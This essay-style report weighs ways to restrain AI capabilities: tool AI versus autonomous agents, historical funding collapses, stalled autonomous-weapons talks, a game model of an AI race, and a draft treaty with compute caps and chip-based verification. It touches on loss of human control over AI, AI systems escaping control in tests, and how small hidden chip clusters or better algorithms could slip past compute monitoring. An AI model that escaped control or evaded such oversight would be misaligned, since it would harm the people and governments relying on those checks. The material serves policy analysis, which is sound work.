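Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, but writes in a personal capacity, shares some of Aguirre's hopes. He thinks there may be many useful designs that are narrower or less independent, and that restraint can mean steering AI development as well as stopping it. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, and warns advocates not to play them down.

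A comparison shows why he may be right. Suppose an expert whose time costs $60 an hour needs eight hours to do a job without AI. With a good tool, the expert needs two hours. With an autonomous agent that does the whole job, the expert spends only 15 minutes checking the work.

| Cost of one job | Expert with a tool | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | $120 | $15 |
| Running the AI | $5 | $20 |
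| Total | $125 | $35 |

The tool does the job for far less than the $480 it used to cost, but the agent saves another $90. Cheaper computing won't close the gap, because nearly all of the tool's cost is wages. If running AI became ten times cheaper, the tool would still cost $120.50, and the agent would cost $17.

Safety could still make the tool the better purchase. Suppose the agent sometimes makes a mistake that does $10,000 of damage. If the company pays for all of it, the tool is cheaper once the agent is more than 0.9 percentage points more likely than the tool to make that mistake. But if nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, the company will choose the agent until the difference reaches 9 points. The harms that worry Aguirre most, such as people losing control of AI, would fall almost entirely on others. A safer design therefore has to match the agent's quality, and its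 extra cost can't be more than about what the buyer would have paid for the failures it prevents. Laws that made companies pay for more of the harm would help safer designs compete.

The substitute would also have to keep up as agents improve, and it would have to stay a tool. A narrow system is much harder to turn into an agent than a general model that only answers questions. In 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that turned GPT-4 into a crude agent by letting it set its own next steps and act on them. It often got stuck, but it showed how little extra software a general model needs to become an agent.

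Narrow systems are already the better choice in some fields. Nobody needs a general agent to play chess, because Stockfish, a free program that runs on a phone, beats every human player. But a software project mixes planning, writing, testing and dealing with surprises, and customers who want help with all of it are paying for generality and autonomy, the properties that Aguirre would limit.

Aguirre doesn't expect tool AI to win in the market by itself, so he would cap the computing power available for AI and have governments pay for secure, controllable systems. In his plan, tool AI mainly reduces what people would give up under a ban. In the model used earlier, a better substitute raises S, the value of what the same money would buy instead. With V=10 and R=7, raising S from 6 to 9 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a state from cheating from 57 percent to 14 percent. So a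 good tool could help an agreement hold even if it would never displace agents without the agreement.

### Disappointment

AI has lost its funders before. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to produce machine intelligence within about ten years. Japan had announced a large AI programme the year before, and the Reagan administration feared losing the lead in technology. DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the programme by 1993, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020).

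The planners pictured it as a pyramid, with better chips at the bottom and AI at the top. Many processors working in parallel would supply the speed that earlier research had lacked. To persuade Congress, DARPA promised specific military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle.

Researchers made progress on particular tasks but could not generalise it. A vision system that worked for navigation was no use in a factory. Saul Amarel, who took over the office responsible for the programme in 1985, thought general AI had been too ambitious a goal from the start, and he redirected the work towards narrower military systems. Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget at the end of that year, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. A plan for a second phase moved "machine intelligence" under the heading of "software", but DARPA never released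 it. By 1990 the original AI goals were gone, though some of the work on speech recognition and language did reach military and commercial users.

Researchers returned to the aim after the technology improved. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none got further than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto easily won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. They had trained it on two graphics cards. Companies then scaled up the same approach until one language model could write, translate and program. The planners of 1983 were right that parallel processors would matter, but they needed far more of them, and they also needed programs that learned instead of following rules written by experts.

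Disappointment effectively paused the pursuit of general AI on that scale for about two decades, though university research continued. That is far longer than the few years Carlsmith thinks an international agreement could probably secure. But funders left because general AI didn't work and came back when it did, so nobody gave up a capability they had.

Investors could lose interest again, partly because spending can't keep growing at its present rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Even after adjusting for inflation, that quarter's spending was more than three times the cost of the Strategic Computing programme. Epoch AI estimates that spending is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, Anthropic's spending alone would rise from about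 $40 billion a year now to $640 billion a year in two years.

A funding crash would probably slow the development of stronger models, which people who want more time for safety research might welcome. It would do little to remove existing models. The Strategic Computing programme left few general systems that anyone could keep using, whereas a bankrupt AI company today would leave models that its creditors could sell or run.

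Funders might also abandon a system because it endangered them, as the Davy Crockett endangered its own crew. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that if a superintelligent AI would probably destroy the world, including its maker, it is as useless to build as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. In Grace's view, no economic force pushes anyone to build either one. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when a technology is valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

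Her point about superintelligence is right if the people building it agree about the danger. She acknowledges that they may not, or may care more about a chance of success than about later harm. There is also no clear point at which building more capable AI stops being useful and becomes suicidal. Each new model may be worth more to its developer than the last until one is catastrophic, and a developer can't learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

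### What AI is worth now

For any of these routes to remove AI capabilities, the capabilities would have to become less valuable relative to their cost. The evidence so far suggests the opposite is happening.

Some of the best evidence comes from AI research itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on an index that combines many tests. METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI's help adds roughly 0.7 of a year's progress, at the old pace,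 to each year.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Still, METR has been critical of such claims before. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

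A good AI model helps its developer build the next one. None of the weapons in the seven cases did this; a battleship, for example, did not help a shipyard design a better one. A company that gave up its best models would therefore lose the use of them now and also make slower progress on future models.

AI is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites other research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Even at 3.2-fold a year, the cost would fall by about 90 percent in two years.

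As AI gets cheaper to use, it becomes less likely to be given up as obsolete. When the Royal Navy gave up the *Vanguard*, it could spend the ship's crew and money on something better. A company that stops using a model that costs a few cents a day saves almost nothing, so even a small benefit is enough reason to keep it. Only developing new frontier models is still expensive enough that someone might give it up to save money.

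This activity may be worth less than it seems. Writing code faster doesn't help much if people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find customers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none of them completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Both points are good reasons to distrust measures of AI's value based on lines of code or test scores. They are weak evidence that AI is becoming obsolete, because a cheap model that performs worse than an employee can still save that employee time.

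Customers behave as though AI is worth paying for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Some of those customers may be experimenting and will stop if the results disappoint them. Revenue growth also doesn't show whether the companies are profitable. But demand would have to fall very far before companies had no reason to keep selling models they had already built.

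Most of these customers are civilians, which is perhaps the biggest difference from the weapons in the seven cases. Only navies bought battleships, so battleships disappeared when navies stopped wanting them. AI is more like chlorine, which armies stopped using as a weapon but factories still make in large quantities to treat water and produce plastics. If every army decided that AI was useless in war, companies would still have commercial reasons to build more capable models, and armies that changed their minds could buy them.

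## Could AI capabilities be held back by agreement?

Governments could agree not to use AI for particular military purposes, or not to build more capable AI at all. An agreement on military uses could be narrow, like the ban on blinding lasers, but an agreement on capability would also restrict civilian industry. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, while the most detailed plans for limiting capability come from researchers.

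### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement that produced the laser ban. It has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Supporters of a treaty had some reason for hope before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries backed a UN resolution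 on 29 October, which he sees as a sign of broad support for controls.

The conference achieved much less. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, then joined the United States in spending the week weakening the text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, under the draft, experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

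The experts will write their text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Either country can still veto a binding text in 2028, so the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, seems generous in calling the result a "significant step forward".

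Both countries would lose more from this ban than they did from the ban on lasers. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself may still hit its target. The main alternative is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which limits its range and can snag. Compliance would also be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army can change the software after the inspectors leave.

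Natalie Nunn, a lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, draws drafting lessons from the convention's older rules. The protocol on incendiary weapons covers only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have long argued about which munitions that includes. Nunn would therefore ban selecting and attacking human targets without meaningful human control, whatever machine does it. Nunn would also require armies to keep logs, which would help investigators after an attack on civilians, although the army under suspicion would keep them.

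Campaigners now want to move the talks to another forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, urges governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Nunn had already suggested that a breakaway forum might be necessary, and Tefera and colleagues favour the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munitions treaty. Enough governments might attend, since Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

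The United States and Russia would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons, and recent withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that some members would leave if they felt threatened. It might still be worth having. A ban limited to weapons that target people would let armies keep autonomous weapons for use against tanks and missiles, much as the mine treaty lets them keep anti-vehicle mines. Countries could then join without giving up the uses they value most.

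Agreement may be easier to reach on nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, but leaders have little to gain from handing over the decision and a lot to lose from a false alarm. A government is most tempted to hand it over when it fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation. The system could pass on authority to launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, but officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

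A country could keep all of these promises and still build an AI system that nobody could control. To prevent that, governments would have to limit capability itself.

### Carlsmith's game

Researchers need time to learn how to control each generation of AI before companies build the next. AI can speed up their work, but it can't remove the need for time. Carlsmith argues that some people admit slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive, yet still oppose it, and that if it is the only way, their plan amounts to dying. This argument won't persuade people who think that scenario is fantasy, and Carlsmith doesn't aim it at them.

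Carlsmith then imagines two countries that could each race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. One puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and gives it more say over the future. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent.

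Whether going slowly is worth it depends on how much the country minds losing. This report extends Carlsmith's game with a calculation that assigns a value of 0 to extinction, 1 to a future led by the country itself, and v to a future led by its rival. If both countries go slowly and survive, the result is worth (1 + v)/2, halfway between the values of the two futures.

When both go slowly, the country has a 90 percent chance of that result, so it expects 0.45(1 + v). If it rushes alone, it has a 50 percent chance of leading the future and expects 0.5. Going slowly is the best reply to a slow rival if 0.45(1 + v) is more than 0.5, or v is above about 0.11. The country would therefore still prefer to go slowly if it thought its rival's future was only an eighth as good as its own.

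Carlsmith gives no figure for a race in which both countries rush, so the table assumes that each would have an even chance of finishing first. The last column is for a government that thinks the risk is only 20 percent if anyone rushes.

| Outcome for one country | Carlsmith's risks, v = 0.5 | Carlsmith's risks, v = 0.05 | 20 percent risk from rushing, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.675 | 0.473 | 0.675 |
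| It rushes, the rival goes slowly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| It goes slowly, the rival rushes | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

With Carlsmith's risks and v at 0.5, each country does best by copying the other, as in a Stag Hunt. If v falls to 0.05, the game becomes a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

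Countries in a Stag Hunt still need to trust each other. With v at 0.5, a country should go slowly if it thinks its rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. With v at 0.2, that threshold rises to 84 percent. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush, and the rival can reason the same way.

False beliefs can do even more damage. The government in the last column rushes whatever its rival does, because it expects to do better by rushing in either case (0.8 rather than 0.675, and 0.6 rather than 0.4). Its rival may accept Carlsmith's risks and want a slowdown, but should also rush if it expects the first government to do so. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent however AI is built expects the same from a joint slowdown as from a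 race, so even a small drawback to delay would stop it from signing an agreement.

Nobody can measure these risks well, and a sceptical government might be right. But if it acted on that view and was wrong, everyone else would face the consequences too.

### A draft treaty

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Carlsmith cites it as a plan for a case where the United States and China both join willingly and press other countries to do the same.

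The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, or 20 times the limit. Companies could not train new frontier models in the usual way, but people could keep using existing ones.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. Governments would also track new chips, starting at the factory.

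Companies train models on 100,000 chips or more, but even sixteen can do a lot of computation if they run for long enough. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A hidden cluster just below the sixteen-chip limit could therefore do a little work that should have been monitored, but it would take years to break the main ban.

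The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient or violations harder to detect. If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the treaty and built dangerous AI, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on its facilities.

Inspectors might get some help from the chips themselves. Carlsmith lists several methods that Anthony Aguirre, the advocate of tool AI, has discussed:

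- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender.
- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a large secret cluster.
- A chip could stop after a set amount of work until it receives a new licence.
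- A chip could keep a signed record of a training run, so that a developer could prove how much computation the run had used.

These methods would have to withstand a government that had the chips in its own laboratories and years to take them apart. They would probably work better against smugglers and companies than against a major power.

### How the plan compares with past agreements

The limits on battleships and intermediate-range missiles began with few parties and covered weapons whose factories or shipyards were easy to find. The limits also required governments to reveal only what they could tolerate revealing.

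An agreement on AI could start with few parties, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. But China is trying hard to make its own advanced chips, and cheaper AI would let more countries acquire dangerous capabilities. The INF Treaty was weakened in a similar way when China, which was not a party, built missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

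The largest data centres are as easy to see as shipyards. One with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, along with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Small clusters are harder to spot, since sixteen H100s fit in a cabinet or two. Counting buildings also reveals less than counting ships did. A data centre training a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

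Verifying an agreement could mean revealing commercial and military secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare. Counting chips reveals little, and a signed record of how many operations they performed need not reveal much more. The problem is worst when a developer asks for permission to build something new. Inside one country, a regulator can study the company's evidence in confidence, as aviation regulators do with a new aircraft. Carlsmith points out that an international panel might include people working for a rival government. If the United States showed such a panel how its next model worked, it would have to assume that China would soon know too, and that any secret Chinese project could use the information.

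A complete halt avoids much of this, just as a complete ban on intermediate-range missiles was easier to verify than a quota. But Carlsmith wants a pause mainly to give researchers time to make AI safe, and he expects AI systems to do much of that research. A complete halt might therefore waste much of the time it gained.

An AI agreement could also collapse faster than the old ones. When Japan left the naval treaties, it needed years to build the *Yamato*. A country with registered data centres could expel the inspectors and begin a forbidden training run the same day. Destroying chips, as the INF Treaty required for missiles, would slow this down but would cost the economy a great deal.

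Carlsmith suggests building the approved data centres where other countries could attack them if the agreement broke down. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals even without an agreement, but Carlsmith thinks this would be dangerously unstable because it depends on nobody finding a good defence. Deliberately exposed data centres have the same weakness, and governments would be reluctant to leave such a valuable industry open to attack.

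### Would China cheat?

Opponents of a deal often say that China would cheat. They have reason to worry about any rival, since the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for almost 20 years and Russia cheated on the INF Treaty. China would have similar doubts about the United States, which is ahead in AI and has left several arms control treaties.

The game can be used to estimate roughly how much verification a deal would need. Suppose one country secretly rushes while its rival goes slowly, and the rival starts to rush too if it finds out. With Carlsmith's risks and v at 0.5, a country does better by keeping the deal even if nobody is watching, because honesty is worth 0.675 and rushing alone is worth 0.5. Inspectors would be useful only for reassurance. With v at 0.05, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The government that puts the risk from rushing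 at 20 percent would be deterred only by a chance of more than 62 percent, and the one that puts it at 5 percent will cheat unless detection is certain.

The best way to stop a rival from cheating may be to convince it that superintelligence is dangerous. It is hard to do this by argument, because a competitor's warning looks like a trick to slow the rival down. Shared evidence of AI systems escaping control in tests might be more convincing. Carlsmith expects political will to change as such evidence builds up and AI affects more people's lives. He thinks an effort on the scale of the Second World War is possible if governments become frightened enough.

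Even a government that believed AI was dangerous might break an agreement if it thought its own engineers could avoid the danger. Detecting the violation would do little good if the government had already built the banned system.

### Better algorithms

A project that inspectors miss would probably have few chips, but better algorithms would let it do more with them. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match their paused models in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

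A pause should slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, though automated research could speed it up again. It is also very hard to verify that a foreign government has no small team working on algorithms, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. If each country assumes that the other is still improving its algorithms, both may keep racing in secret while they obey the limits on chips.

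The parties to a treaty could respond by lowering its limits. But a limit that began at 10²⁴ operations and halved every eight months would fall to 10²² in about four and a half years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in 18 days, so inspectors would by then be looking for a single room instead of a large data centre.

Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing could hold for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. This seems about right if large training runs remain necessary. A few years would be short compared with the 15 years the naval limits lasted, but Carlsmith thinks they would be the most valuable years for safety research.

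### Who would control the limits?

An organisation strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious objections to capability restraint, although it applies to some forms of restraint more than others. A company that slows down alone gains no power over anyone else. The US Federal Aviation Administration builds no aircraft but can forbid them to fly, and a national AI regulator could work the same way.

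The United States and China have no neutral regulator over them, so governments might merge their research into one international project that controls both the rules and the most powerful AI. Or one country might become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits for cooperating. Such a coalition could enforce safety rules, but everyone else would have to trust it to give up its advantage or use it well.

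It might help if governments divided authority among several bodies and made the arrangement expire unless they renewed it. An unrestrained race could also end with one company or government in charge, so refusing to create a regulator does not remove the danger. Still, safeguards written by the most powerful members may not bind them for long, and Carlsmith is right to worry most about plans that rely on military dominance.

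Restraint could also help authoritarian countries catch up, particularly if democracies slow down alone or share their methods in order to get new models approved. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates too often dismiss this risk. An agreement that froze every country's AI capabilities at their current level would avoid some of it, but countries that were behind would have less reason to sign.

### The cost of waiting

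Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and greatly extend people's lives, so delaying it would also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, if only people alive today count, even a perfectly managed slowdown should usually be short, perhaps a few years at most once developers have the best systems they can make safe. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom's conclusion holds even if superintelligence would initially be 99 percent likely to kill everyone. The conclusion depends mainly on how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

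Waiting a year to build superintelligence improves a person's chance of surviving to enjoy a safe version if the risk that it kills everyone falls by more than d(1 − r)/(1 − d), where r is the current risk and d is the person's chance of dying of something else that year. Carlsmith puts d at about 0.75 percent, the world's average death rate. If r is 50 percent, it has to fall by only about 0.4 percentage points a year to justify waiting. Bostrom puts d at 2.5 percent, which raises the required fall to about 1.3 points.

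In Carlsmith's game, going slowly cuts the risk from 50 to 10 percent. Even at Bostrom's death rate, a person would have a better chance of surviving by waiting 23 years for that reduction than by rushing now. A shorter pause might still be better. If most of the reduction came in the first three years, more people might die during the rest of the wait than the further reduction would save.

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith calls a glaring moral omission. If the aim is to protect humanity's whole future, the drawback of delay is the risk of another catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 percent a year, so a much smaller improvement in safety would justify waiting than in Bostrom's calculation. That figure is a guess, and the risk could rise during a pause if weaker AI made biological weapons easier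 to produce.

Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason not to demand near-certainty before development resumes, but it gives little reason to reject a pause of a few years while researchers are learning quickly. It would be a stronger objection to a pause if they had stopped making progress.

### Restraint without a treaty

A government can restrain companies in its own country without a treaty, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about international agreements. The government could require a company to show an independent regulator that its next model would be safe before building it, much as the operator of a nuclear power station must. This would stop companies in one country from undercutting each other on safety, but foreign competitors could still race ahead.

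A company can also act alone. If it has a lead of six months, it can spend some of that time on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This gains no more time than the length of the lead, and the company may have to race to get the lead. It could also drop out of the race and publish its safety research, but its competitors might ignore the research.

Public appeals have achieved little so far. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

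The more recent appeals call for government action. The appeal that AI company employees made to the US government in July 2026 did not depend on their employers stopping while competitors continued. In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute responded by urging people to press companies to limit AI that improves itself.

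A dispute over cryptography then showed how companies might respond when a government asks them to stop. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement did not announce a pause.

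The companies did accept other limits. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies will replace the cryptography in their own systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

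Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their experience supports this, since the two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. If five other groups each had an independent 20 percent chance of doing the same in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67 percent. Secrecy might therefore give defenders only a short time.

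But the argument works better for cryptography than for AI in general. The weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and finding them early gives people time to switch to a replacement that already exists. The US government has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect it. A dangerous superintelligence, by contrast, does not exist until somebody builds it, and nobody has a safe replacement for it.

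The companies also have a commercial interest in continuing their research, so their judgement that a pause would not help is not impartial. Still, two fierce competitors agreed within days on a public account of what they would withhold, and both worked closely with the government. The two companies faced a specific danger and could limit what they shared without giving up their models.
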